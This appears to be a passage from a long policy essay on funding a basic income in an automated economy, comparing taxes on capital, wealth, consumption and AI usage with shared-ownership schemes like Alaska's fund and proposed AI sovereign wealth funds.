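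This is a reasonable objection to the prediction of mass unemployment, but a weaker one to the argument about the capital share. When the factory doubles its output without raising wages, labour's share of the revenue halves. It recovers only when competitors buy the same robots and drive the price down, as Nieswandt expects. The result therefore depends on competition, as in the earlier example of the accounting firm. Nieswandt also relied on what she described as a consensus among AI researchers that AI would remain limited to narrow and highly repetitive tasks. That view is out of date. Growiec and colleagues describe models that already work as agents and can complete increasingly long tasks.

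Her second objection holds up better. Even if the work disappeared, she argues, a basic income justified by need would leave unchallenged the owners' claim to everything the machines earn. An earlier version of her argument, the World Economic Forum's *The Automation Argument for a basic income. Does it add up?*, calls such a payment "a charity toward those who cannot work". The laid-off worker gets no right to the machines' proceeds, and other citizens support the worker through their taxes. Nieswandt leaves open whether there are other good reasons for a basic income.

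The objection applies almost entirely to a payment funded by wage taxes, since people who still had jobs would support those who didn't, while owners kept all their profits. It applies less to the offsetting tax, because the government would collect part of the income from the machines every year and divide it equally. But the same people would still own the machines and decide how to use them and whether to build more.

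## What happens when capital is taxed to pay for it

The 20 per cent tax brings the ten owners' share of income back to 38 per cent only if they keep investing as before. In the hundred-person economy after automation, capital worth 500 earns 60 a year, or 12 per cent, and the tax cuts the owners' return to 9.6 per cent. If some investments are no longer worthwhile at that return, owners invest less and workers pay part of the tax through lower wages.

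### How the tax can reach workers

A tax on capital leaves owners with less of the return, so they may save less or invest abroad. If they do, firms replace fewer machines as the old ones wear out. Each worker then has less equipment and produces less, so wages fall. As capital becomes scarcer, it earns more before tax, and the amount of capital stops falling once the after-tax return is high enough for owners to maintain what remains.

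How far this goes depends on the return that owners insist on. In the extreme case, they hold out for the old 12 per cent after tax, so capital has to earn 15 per cent before tax. If the elasticity of substitution is one, capital income stays at half of output, and

return before tax = 0.5 × output ÷ capital

output = 120 × √(capital ÷ 500)

The return reaches 15 per cent when capital has shrunk to 320 and output to 96.

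| | No tax | 20% tax, owners don't react | 20% tax, owners still get 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 500 | 500 | 320 |
| Output | 120 | 120 | 96 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Payments to everyone | 0 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Income of the ninety | 66 | 74.4 | 59.5 |
| Income of the ten | 54 | 45.6 | 36.5 |
| The ten's share | 45% | 38% | 38% |

The ten's share of income falls to 38 per cent whether or not owners react to the tax. But if owners react fully, the ninety end up with a combined income of 59.5, less than the 62 they had before automation. The ninety gain from the tax only if capital shrinks by less than about a fifth.

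The middle column also applies to the first years of the tax, because existing machines keep running. People working when the tax begins may therefore gain from it while their children lose.

In standard models, savers accept nothing below a fixed after-tax return, so owners would eventually bear none of the tax. In the model of Moll and colleagues, saving responds less strongly to returns, so owners would bear some of the tax even in the long run.

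Wages also become more sensitive to the tax as automation proceeds. If firms are competitive and returns to scale are constant, each 1 per cent rise in the pre-tax return lowers wages by about κ/(1 − κ) per cent, where κ is the capital share. The fall is 0.7 per cent when the capital share is 40 per cent and 2.3 per cent when it is 70 per cent. This effect stops mattering much only when wages are a very small part of people's income.

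### When owners bear the tax

The wage effect disappears if the tax falls only on economic rent and spares the return that investors require, which Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, call the "normal return". Suppose half of the owners' 60 is rent. A 40 per cent tax on that half raises 12, the same as the 20 per cent tax on the full 60, but every investment that was worthwhile before is still worthwhile, so the economy stays in the middle column. If Barkai is right that pure profits have grown a great deal, a tax on rent can now raise more from owners without hurting workers.

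Rent is hard to tell from the normal return, but in theory a cash-flow tax separates them automatically. At a 20 per cent rate, a company that buys $100 of servers deducts the whole cost immediately, saving $20 in tax, and later pays 20 per cent of what the servers earn. The owners have put in $80 and get 80 per cent of the proceeds, so their rate of return is the same as without the tax. The government in effect becomes a partner with a 20 per cent stake, and it gains only on investments that earn more than the normal return.

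For this to work, the government also has to cover its share of companies' losses, which Korinek and Lockwood consider hard to implement. They also point out that a high profit may be a reward for risk. An AI developer's large profit may come from market power, or from a risky investment that succeeded when most rivals' investments failed. A tax that treats all of that profit as rent would discourage other developers from taking similar risks.

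When capital can move abroad, workers bear more of the tax. If a company builds its next data centre in another country, the equipment goes there too, and wages at home suffer, as in the last column. If a company only assigns its patents to a foreign subsidiary, taxable profit leaves the country but the machines stay, so the loss falls on the people who would have received the payments. Owners can also avoid the tax by emigrating, though this works less well for Americans than for Europeans because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

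A country acting alone can raise less by taxing capital than it could if many countries taxed it together. Trammell concludes that under full automation, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, assuming rich people don't become far more philanthropic. No such tax exists, and if one were introduced, each country could attract capital by staying out of it.

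If labour hardly matters for production, a capital tax can't do much harm by lowering wages, but it can still slow the growth of the capital that pays for future transfers. Korinek and Lockwood study an extreme case where autonomous AI systems produce most output and use much of it for purposes other than human consumption. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting. In the simple version of their model, the best annual tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent.

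Suppose capital is worth 500 and grows by 10 per cent a year before tax. A 4 per cent tax pays out 20 in the first year, and the payments then grow by about 6 per cent a year. An 8 per cent tax pays out 40 in the first year, but the payments grow by only about 2 per cent a year, and after eighteen years they are smaller than those from the 4 per cent tax.

### Which taxes reach AI profits

A corporate tax applies to profits even if the company pays no dividends and the shareholders never sell. It raises nothing from a developer that is still making losses, however much its shares rise. It also leaves much of the profit from AI untaxed in countries that import it. If a British insurer pays an American developer $10 million a year to use a model, the insurer deducts the fee as a cost, so British corporate tax doesn't apply to it.

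In the main runs of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, foreign owners of AI earn rent equal to about an eighth of the importing country's output. A tax on robots misses this rent because it applies to physical machines, and a tax on computing mostly misses it because the servers may be abroad. A levy on the developer's revenue from local customers does reach it, as does a withholding tax on the fees leaving the country. If serving another customer costs the developer almost nothing, the levy barely changes its most profitable price, so it has little reason to pass the levy on.

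An income tax on shareholders leaves gains untaxed until the shares are sold, and this delay is worth more the longer an owner waits. Suppose a founder's $1 million of shares grows by 10 per cent a year for thirty years. If the government taxed the gain at 20 per cent every year, the founder would end up with $10.1 million. If it taxed the gain at the same rate only when the founder sold at the end, the founder would keep $14.2 million. If the founder died without selling, the heirs would have $17.4 million in shares and owe no tax on the gain. A higher rate therefore gives owners more reason to hold on to their shares, which they can borrow against if they want to spend.

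A wealth tax closes this gap. In the same simulation, it lowers the Gini coefficient of wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income leaves it almost unchanged. It is plausible that the wealth tax reduces inequality more, since only it directly reduces large fortunes, but 0.15 is much lower than in any actual country. People in the model save fixed fractions of their wages and capital income whatever the after-tax return, so the model rules out the main way a capital tax could hurt workers, which is by discouraging saving.

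The model also assumes mild avoidance. A 3 per cent wealth tax would shrink the declared tax base by about 2 per cent and lead owners to move 6 per cent of household shareholdings offshore. On an asset that earns 5 per cent, that tax takes 60 per cent of the return, so owners would probably try harder than this to avoid it. The simulation is better evidence for the ranking of the two taxes than for the size of the effect.

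### The case for taxing consumption

Korinek and Lockwood prefer taxing consumption mainly because, unlike a tax on capital income, it doesn't penalise saving. Someone with $100 can spend it now or invest it at 5 per cent and spend $432 in thirty years. A 20 per cent tax on capital income doesn't affect the first option but cuts the second by a quarter, to $324. A 25 per cent consumption tax, added to the price, cuts what the person can buy by a fifth in either case, so saving is as attractive as before.

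A constant consumption tax at rate τ is equivalent to taxing all wages and all existing wealth, once, at the rate

τ ÷ (1 + τ)

With τ at 25 per cent, the ten in the hundred-person economy would lose a fifth of the purchasing power of the 400 they own. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government that taxes the normal return could replace that tax with a higher consumption tax, adjust the wage tax and leave everyone at least as well off. They acknowledge that some experts disagree. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, for example, recommend taxing capital income without exempting the normal return.

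The model measures inequality by consumption alone, which leaves out the power that comes with unspent wealth. High consumption taxes also encourage evasion and lead people to do more for themselves at home. If these responses prevent the government from raising the consumption tax far enough, Korinek and Lockwood find that it should tax the normal return as well. A tax of a few percentage points redistributes income immediately and barely distorts saving, but the distortion grows faster than the tax rate.

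Korinek and Lockwood also calculate how quickly wages lose their value as a tax base. If ε is the elasticity of labour supply, meaning how strongly people's working hours respond to after-tax pay, the most that a wage tax can raise as a share of output is

(1 − κ) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − κ)]

If ε is 0.5, the most a tax on wages can raise is 46 per cent of GDP when the capital share κ is 40 per cent, 26 per cent when κ is 70 per cent, and less than 10 per cent when κ is 90 per cent. All American taxes currently raise about 25 per cent of GDP. The government would need a tax rate of more than 80 per cent to raise that much from wages alone with κ at 70 per cent.

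Many proposals in American politics would instead tax the use of AI. Mark Cuban has suggested a federal charge per token, the unit of text in which developers measure usage. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo has suggested a 10 per cent surcharge on what customers pay for tokens, and Amodei has mentioned a 3 per cent levy on revenue from model usage.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* summarises Dave Friedman's objections to Cuban's plan. Developers decide how their software divides text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Token prices have fallen about two-hundred-fold a year. A charge of $1 per million tokens is 10 per cent of a $10 price, but it would be twenty times the price after another year of that decline. A charge on American developers alone would also favour foreign ones.

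The first two objections don't apply to a tax set as a percentage of revenue, and the third doesn't apply if the tax depends on where the customer is. Korinek and Lockwood accept token taxes on this basis, if the taxes fall only on final users and work like a sales tax. They would tax a company's purchases of computing power only in an economy dominated by autonomous AI systems, because such a tax would discourage investment.

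### What the payment would cost

Paying $12,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, or 10 per cent of GDP. That share is smaller than in 2017 because GDP in dollars has grown. Total tax revenue would have to rise by about two-fifths. The next table shows the additional tax rate needed to raise the money from each source if nobody changed their behaviour. The figures for capital income and wealth are round numbers.

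| What the government taxes | Size, as a share of GDP | Additional tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate profits | 12% | 85% |
| All capital income, after depreciation | 30% | 33% |
| Personal income | 80% | 12.5% |
| Consumption | 67% | 15% |
| Household wealth | 500% | 2% |

Corporate profits alone are not enough to pay for the transfer, even though they are near a record high. Taxing all capital income at 33 per cent on top of existing taxes is arithmetically possible, but that rate is well above the 20 per cent in the hundred-person example. The tax would also fall on pension savings and rental income, not only on profits from automation.

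The economist Awal simulated a payment of $10,000 a year and found a similar cost. The payment would add 7.8 per cent of GDP to government spending and require income taxes to rise by 43 per cent. These figures are gross, so the net transfer between people is smaller.

### What workers would choose

*Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2024) models the capital tax rate workers would choose if they cared only about themselves, which is a simple way to test whether capital taxes hurt them. Workers in the model own no capital and spend everything they receive. Entrepreneurs own all the capital and consume 4 per cent of their wealth each year. Workers are the majority, so they set taxes on wages and capital and pay themselves a transfer that excludes entrepreneurs.

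In the long run these workers raise the tax on capital from the American average of 31.9 per cent to 45.4 per cent, and cut the tax on wages from 23.1 to about 9 per cent. They don't tax capital more because that would lower their future wages too much. Even at this rate, capital ends up 22 per cent smaller than under current taxes, output 6 per cent smaller and hourly pay before tax 13 per cent lower. Transfers rise from 8.8 to 14.6 per cent of GDP.

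These effects nearly cancel out, leaving workers' long-run consumption almost the same as under current taxes. Their gain has to come earlier, when they receive larger transfers and capital hasn't yet shrunk. Workers accept a temporary gain because the model assumes they are impatient, discounting the future at 6 per cent a year while entrepreneurs discount it at 4 per cent.

Atolia and colleagues then simulate a wave of automation that lowers the labour share from 60 to 50 per cent over a few decades. Under the workers' policy, output eventually rises by 90 per cent and hourly pay by 69 per cent, while transfers reach 18.2 per cent of GDP. The long-run tax on capital is still 45.4 per cent, but workers vote for a lower rate during the transition because it speeds up investment, which raises their wages sooner.

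Compared with leaving tax rates fixed, this temporary cut is worth 0.7 per cent of consumption to workers and 21.6 per cent to entrepreneurs. Workers gain so much less because they fund the cut by giving up transfers now, and near the best policy that loss is almost as large as their gain from higher wages and transfers later. Entrepreneurs give up nothing, keep more of their income and own the additional capital.

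The figures measure only the gain from adjusting taxes. Automation itself raises workers' long-run consumption by 75 per cent and entrepreneurs' by 137 per cent. Atolia and colleagues suggest this may be one reason many technology entrepreneurs favour a basic income, since workers who share in the proceeds of automation will support policies that benefit entrepreneurs even more.

The result depends on what owners do with a tax cut. Entrepreneurs in the model always consume the same fraction of their wealth and can invest only at home, so they put the extra money into domestic capital. If actual owners spent it or bought foreign assets, workers would gain less from the cut or even lose from it.

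### A basic income across generations

Other simulations are much less favourable to a universal transfer. Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, model parents who invest in their children's skills and leave them money. Every adult receives $8,000 a year at 2000 prices, equivalent to about $1,000 a month in 2020. People who are adults when the payment starts are as badly off as if their consumption had fallen by 6 per cent. In the long run, the equivalent loss is 22 per cent and GDP is almost 20 per cent lower.

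In this simulation, a higher tax on wages pays for the transfer, so the results don't test the proposal to share out profits. The tax makes skills less rewarding, so parents invest less in their children, fewer people go to college, and the next generation earns less. When Daruich and Fernández make skills independent of policy, the long-run loss halves. When they instead hold the capital stock and the interest rate fixed, the long-run loss is smaller still, and people who are adults at the start gain.

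Every generation gains on average when a consumption tax funds the transfer, but the gains come from replacing part of the wage tax and would be larger without the basic income. Daruich and Fernández also tried to represent automation by making wages less predictable and spells without work more frequent. The losses shrank but were still sizeable. This version includes the risk of losing a job but not the growth of capital income, which is the reason for taxing owners.

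Such results depend on the details of the model and the size of the payment. In an earlier version of their paper, Daruich and Fernández found that older people gained from the basic income, while younger people and future generations lost. Luduvice (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, replaced the American income security system with a basic income. Output and employment rose when total spending stayed the same, but fell when the payment was $1,000 a month, which also required a steep increase in the consumption tax. *A quantitative evaluation of universal basic income* reports losses for a large majority of current households under every reform it considers, all of which replace means-tested benefits.

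Awal's simulation is the closest to the case at issue because one version funds the transfer with a tax on assets. The results are similar to those of the version funded by an income tax, in which average welfare falls by 6.2 per cent. Output falls because people accumulate less capital and entrepreneurs invest less. The average welfare loss combines gains for workers, retirees and people without a college degree with larger losses for entrepreneurs and graduates. Someone who mainly wants to help the first group may accept that loss, but it would not be acceptable if everyone's welfare counted equally.

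This explains much of the disagreement with Atolia and colleagues. In both models, a generous transfer comes with less capital and lower output. Atolia and colleagues count only the welfare of workers, who in their model are impatient and live forever, so larger payments now can make up for lower wages later. Daruich and Fernández count each generation separately, and later generations inherit fewer skills and less capital without having received the early gains.

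### Slowing automation instead

A government could also tax automation itself, so that less income moves to owners in the first place. Bond and Kremens conclude that workers do better if the government allows automation, then taxes and redistributes the proceeds. Atolia and colleagues reach a similar result. If workers in their model receive a broad transfer and can move between tasks, they never want a higher tax on robots than on other capital.

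*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* examines a tax high enough to stop automation in two scenarios. In the favourable scenario, such a tax lowers average consumption from 1.474 to 1.246 and capital from 4.144 to 2.540. In the unfavourable one, it raises consumption from 0.609 to 1.246. In both cases, the tax can't fund a transfer because there is no automation left to tax.

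The unfavourable scenario assumes that automation roughly triples the rate at which capital wears out and pushes people from high-skilled into low-skilled work. If automation moved people into high-skilled work instead, consumption would be 1.162 at the same level of automation, not far below its level without automation. Both scenarios are thought experiments that compare economies after they have adjusted, so they leave out what people go through during the adjustment.

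A smaller tax does raise a little money. In the unfavourable scenario, a rate of 0.2 cuts automation by almost half and funds a payment of 0.048 per person a year, about 5 per cent of average consumption. Consumption rises from 0.609 to 0.891, mostly because firms automate less. Directing the money to poor, low-paid households more than doubles what the poorest low-skilled group receives, to 0.112, and hardly changes the total.

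The favourable scenario supports a transfer more than it supports stopping automation. Average consumption rises by 18 per cent, but low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 per cent less than they would without automation. These households make up 16 per cent of the population, and restoring their consumption would take about a tenth of the overall gain. Paying every household the same amount would cost about six times as much.

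*Inefficient Automation* (2022) gives a reason for slowing automation even when it makes the economy richer. Laid-off workers may need years to find comparable work, and many can't borrow against their future earnings, so they cut their spending in the meantime. Firms don't fully account for this delay, so they automate too early. The case for a tax depends on the government being unable to give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition. An equal payment to everyone would help, but in the hundred-person economy it replaces only a fifth of a lost wage, so most of the problem would remain.

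## Whether cash or shared ownership reduces wealth concentration

In the hundred-person economy, a 20 per cent tax on capital income, paid out equally, brings the ten owners' share of income back to 38 per cent. But the tax takes none of their capital, so their share of capital changes only gradually, as the tax and the payment change how much each group saves.

### How a transfer changes ownership

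Without a transfer, the ten's share of the capital eventually reaches 88.6 per cent after automation, if they save 40 per cent of their income and the other ninety save 5 per cent. Capital income is half of output, and the tax leaves owners with four-fifths of it, or 40 per cent of output. The remaining 60 per cent reaches people in equal amounts, as wages and payments. If s is the ten's share of the capital, their share of income is

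y = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4s = 0.06 + 0.4s

As before, ownership settles when the ten's share of saving equals their share of the capital:

s = 0.40y ÷ [0.40y + 0.05(1 − y)]

Combining the two gives 0.14s² − 0.089s − 0.024 = 0, so s is 84.0 per cent. This is the same equation as before automation, so the transfer cancels all of the concentration that automation added. The ten still end up with more than the 80 per cent they started with, as they would have without automation.

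The calculation assumes that the ninety save 5 per cent of the payment, as they do of their other income. They receive nine-tenths of the payments, which is 9 per cent of output. If they spend all of that, the equation becomes

s = 0.40y ÷ [0.40y + 0.05(1 − y − 0.09)]

and s rises to 86.6 per cent. The next table adds two more cases.

| Part of the payment that the ninety save | The ten's long-run share of capital |
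|---|---|
| None | 86.6% |
| 5% | 84.0% |
| 13% | 80% |
| All of it | 43% |

Raising the tax reduces wealth concentration less than one might expect. If the saving rates are again 40 and 5 per cent of all income, a tax of 33 per cent would hold the ten's share of capital at 80 per cent. Reducing their share to half would require a tax of 94 per cent, even if they kept investing as before. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* similarly finds that an income tax and a basic income leave wealth inequality almost unchanged.

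The payment could also increase wealth concentration by leading people to save less. People save partly for old age and partly in case they lose their jobs, and a secure income for life weakens both reasons. If the ninety responded by saving less than about 3.6 per cent of their total income, down from 5, the ten would eventually own more of the capital than they would with no transfer. No country has permanently introduced a universal basic income, as Growiec and colleagues point out, so there is no direct evidence of how a large, lifelong payment would affect saving. The best available evidence comes from temporary payments.

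### A trial of $1,000 a month

The largest American trial began in November 2020. Two non-profit organisations in Illinois and Texas paid 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. OpenResearch ran the study. OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, contributed more than $24 million, though The 19th (2024) reports that OpenResearch operates independently of both.

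Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes below three times the poverty line. Their household income averaged about $29,900 a year, so the payment raised it by roughly 40 per cent. They had almost no capital; half had a net worth of about zero or less.

In a study of unconditional cash transfers, recipients spent most of the money. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, found that recipients' measured spending was about $310 a month higher than the control group's, with food, rent and transport making up more than half of the difference. Surveys miss a good deal of spending, and a later version by Bartik and colleagues that corrects for this implies that recipients spent between 56 and 74 cents of each extra dollar.

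Recipients' financial assets rose by between $1,000 and $2,300, but their debts rose too, partly because some took out car loans. The best estimate is that their net worth ended up about $1,000 lower than the control group's, but this is imprecise, and the data rule out only gains of more than $5,700. After 30 months, around the time of the last long survey, recipients had received $28,500 more than the control group, so a $5,700 gain would mean they had kept a fifth of the extra money. The trial therefore can't rule out that recipients would keep 13 per cent, the share needed to hold the ten's ownership at 80 per cent, but it gives no reason to expect that they would.

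Recipients also worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by a similar amount, according to the January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* by Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024). For each dollar of transfer, the household's other income fell by 28 cents. People mainly used the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the trial detected no significant overall increase in college degrees or new businesses, which might have raised their wealth later.

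Other evidence is more mixed. The Jain Family Institute's *Household Responses to Guaranteed Income* reports that debts and spending fell among recipients in Compton, California, who got about $450 a month for two years. Norwegian lottery winners, whom Bartik and colleagues use as a comparison, had spent about 85 per cent of their winnings by the third year. If the ninety likewise kept 15 per cent of every payment, the ten's share would fall slightly below 80 per cent, but the lottery winners may well have gone on spending after the third year.

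### Why the trial can't settle the question

Participants knew from the start that the trial would stop after three years. In standard theory, people save more of a temporary payment than of a permanent one, because they'll need the money when the payments end, but these recipients saved almost nothing. Bartik and colleagues still suggest that governments interested in building wealth might consider more permanent payments. For example, someone who expects $1,000 a month for life could commit to a mortgage that would be risky with only three years of payments.

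The size of the payment may also matter. The Minneapolis Fed describes a model by the economists Bianchi and Kaplan in which a poor household spends every extra dollar until it has about $10,000 of wealth, then saves more than half of each further dollar. If the model is right, one can't predict the effect of a large national programme by multiplying the effect of a small one, because much of the extra money would go to households that are already past the threshold or that the payment would push past it.

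A trial this small also doesn't change the rest of the economy. Donors provided the money, so nobody's taxes went up, and the trial couldn't measure the effect of a tax. In the hundred-person economy, the tax accounts for about half of the improvement in ownership, because it cuts the amount the ten save in the first year from 21.6 to 18.2.

A universal payment would also affect prices and wages in ways a trial doesn't measure. A thousand recipients spread over nineteen or so counties hardly affect rents, but if every tenant in Dallas had another $1,000 a month, landlords could charge more, and part of the payment would go to property owners, concentrating wealth. However, if millions of people worked fewer hours, employers might have to pay more per hour, which would spread wealth.

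### Giving everyone a share of the capital

If people spend their cash transfers, a government could instead give them capital that they can't spend. Universal basic capital gives everyone part ownership of productive assets. Growiec and colleagues mention several designs. One would require large firms to give some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal, non-tradable "supershares" to everyone. Another, from the 1990s, would distribute coupons that people could exchange only for shares in mutual funds.

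Suppose a public fund takes a fifth of all the capital in the hundred-person economy and holds it equally for everyone. The ten's own holdings drop from 400 to 320, but their tenth of the fund adds 10, which gives them 330, or 66 per cent of all capital. The fund earns 12 a year and pays each person 0.12. The ten now receive 6 in wages and 39.6 in capital income (66 per cent of 60), for a total of 45.6.

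They receive exactly that under the 20 per cent tax. This illustrates the main comparison in Growiec and colleagues' survey of policies. Cash funded by a capital tax can produce the same distribution of income as universal basic capital, but only universal basic capital changes who owns the capital. A 100 per cent tax and complete common ownership would both equalise capital income, but under the tax a few people would still hold the assets.

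Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to work less well in practice, because owners who keep their assets have a reason to hide them, understate their value or move them abroad. They call this speculative. Public ownership invites similar behaviour when the fund first collects the shares. One remedy they mention is to base each company's contribution on its domestic sales, so that moving its headquarters doesn't reduce the contribution.

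Their model also leaves out saving. It assumes that inequality in capital ownership stays the same unless a policy changes it directly, so a cash payment can't affect it. In the hundred-person economy, the payment does change this inequality, but only by 4.6 points over several decades.

Universal basic capital has another advantage in their account, because its payments automatically grow with the capital stock, whereas a cash payment keeps up only if the law ties it to capital income. But if the fund in the example pays out all of its income while private owners go on investing, its share of the capital drops from 20 to about 8 per cent in twenty years. To keep its share, it has to reinvest about 5.4 of the 12 it earns in the first year, which leaves 6.6 for payments. The ten's long-run share of the capital is then about 70 per cent, compared with 84.0 per cent under the cash transfer,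 but everyone gets little more than half as much cash at the start. Avoiding that trade-off would require owners to keep contributing new shares, which would in effect be a tax.

The policy would also stop reducing inequality if people could freely sell or accumulate these shares, as Growiec and colleagues note. In the saving equation, the ten's long-run share depends on saving rates, wages and the capital share, but not on the starting distribution. If the fund gave everyone ordinary shares and closed, the ten's ownership would fall to 66 per cent and then climb back towards 88.6 per cent because they save more. A ban on sales prevents most of this, provided people can't borrow against the shares or offset them by saving less elsewhere.

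However, the ban makes the shares less useful. A share that nobody can sell is closer to a permanent income. Its owner can't use it to raise six months' rent now, so it gives them little of the independence that Meade valued in property.

One could also count the cash payment as wealth. At a return of 12 per cent, a secure claim to 12 a year is worth 100, the same as the fund. On that accounting, the tax and the equal payment also reduce the ten's share of wealth to 66 per cent. Whether cash reduces wealth concentration therefore depends partly on whether a promise from the government counts as wealth. It might count for someone's retirement, if the promise is reliable. But the promise gives nobody a vote in a company, and a later parliament can withdraw it.

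### Alaska's dividend

Alaska is the best-known case of a government that owns capital and pays everyone from it. The state's Permanent Fund, built from oil revenue, held $83 billion in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That is about $112,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. The dividend that year was $1,000, or 0.9 per cent of that amount.

The dividend is small because most of the money withdrawn from the fund isn't paid out to residents. Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024) reports that the 2024 dividend, about $1,360, used 25 per cent of what the legislature withdrew that year. The state can spend the rest on public services, which also benefit residents but don't give them income.

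The legislature sets the amount each year, so it has to weigh the dividend against other spending. In April 2026, a state House committee proposed about $3,800 a person while Senate leaders wanted $1,000, as KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reports. The final payment was close to the Senate leaders' figure, at $1,200 including $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

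A $1,000 dividend can't change much about work or inequality. If Alaskans responded like the households in the OpenResearch trial, it would reduce each recipient's household earnings by $280 a year. The dividend adds 5 per cent to an income of $20,000 and half a per cent to an income of $200,000, so it narrows relative gaps only a little. Vivalt and colleagues also consider it too small to show how people would respond to a large transfer.

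Alaska shows that public ownership can last while the payment it funds rises and falls. Its fund was easier to start than an AI fund would be, because the state receives royalties on oil from its own land and didn't have to take shares from anyone.

### Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

The most ambitious American proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in their own stock, according to his office's *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* values the fund at $7 trillion and puts its initial payout at 5 per cent a year, or just over $1,000 for every American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan would also fund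 housing and other public needs.

The $350 billion payout is about 1 per cent of GDP. Offsetting the whole measured shift towards capital since 2000 would require a payment about eight times as large.

The fund would do more to spread ownership, though less than the 50 per cent figure suggests. American households hold about $160 trillion in wealth, or five times GDP. If half of the fund's $7 trillion of stock came from the richest 1 per cent, who own about half of all company shares, and everyone owned the fund equally, the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth would fall from 32.5 to about 30.4 per cent. If all of the stock came from them, their share would fall to about 28 per cent, still above the 22.5 per cent they held in 1990.

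According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, Altman floated a much smaller plan, in which leading AI companies would each give 5 per cent of their equity to an American fund. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price in November, so its contribution would be $55 billion, or roughly $160 per American. Paying out 5 per cent of that annually would give each American $8 a year.

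In *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, Stan (2026) reported that President Trump also planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan reported that no legal mechanism existed for doing this with AI companies. Fortune (2026) notes that income from the government's existing shareholdings goes to the government without any defined use. Such a stake makes the government richer, but it spreads ownership among citizens only if the law gives them a claim on it.

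### What happens when the companies do badly

Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds such as Norway's and Alaska's. A producing oil field brings in cash, for example, whereas OpenAI has operated at a loss since it began. A fund that holds shares in such companies can pay people only by selling shares. If it sells 5 per cent of its remaining shares every year, a 50 per cent stake shrinks to 18 per cent after twenty years. The payments might still grow if share prices rose fast enough, but most of the ownership would be back in private hands.

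A fund that holds only AI shares is also risky, although part of that risk is useful. Korinek and Lockwood, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, see shared ownership of AI companies as insurance against the different ways AI might develop. If AI replaces many workers, the shares are likely to be worth a lot when those workers need the money. If AI falls short of expectations, the shares lose value but people keep their jobs. The insurance fails if AI replaces workers but competition keeps the developers' profits low, as in the earlier example of the accounting firm whose clients got the gain. A fund that held shares in every company would be safer in that case.

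Taking half of a company's shares once doesn't discourage past investment, but it may discourage future investment, because investors in a new AI company would have to consider that the government might do it again. A tax announced in advance, with deductions for the cost of investing, avoids this problem but builds a public stake much more slowly.

### Who controls the companies

Cash does not change who controls companies. The ten owners can receive 38 per cent of income and still decide what all the firms build, whom they employ and which politicians they support. This matters more as work disappears. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the fear that people in rich countries would lose the leverage they have from being essential to creating wealth. People who only receive a payment cannot strike, so they have only their votes to withhold.

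The same source quotes Altman, who wants to use taxes on capital to "directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who suspects that a basic income will be only a small part of a solution. Both remarks leave open who would control the companies. Distributing non-voting shares, like those Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, would spread the income but leave the founders in charge.

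Sanders's bill would give the fund voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could block decisions that harm the public. The fund would need the seats because, at a company such as Anthropic, half of the ordinary shares would not outvote the founders' special share.

An independent commission would manage the fund and vote its shares, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* adds that the president would nominate the commission's members and the Senate would confirm them. Citizens would own the shares but not vote them, and much of the power would move from a few founders to a few officials. That would be an improvement if the officials answer to voters, but it would be dangerous if a president appoints loyalists who then influence both the government and the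 most powerful AI companies.

Owning shares would also give the government a conflict of interest. If a merger of two AI developers raised their profits by $10 billion a year, a fund that owned half of each would gain $5 billion, and the officials who ought to block the merger would work for a government that benefited from it. A capital tax creates a milder conflict because it also raises more money when profits rise. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises the goals of democratic control and shared gains but disagrees with Sanders about how to reach them.

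One way to spread control would be to let each person vote their own share. Most people would probably ignore the ballots, as most small shareholders do now, but they could hand their votes to a union, a charity or a pension fund they trusted. This would give the public some influence over companies without giving the government all of it. It would also make the fund harder to abolish, since a future government would have to take shares from named individuals rather than just change a line in the budget.
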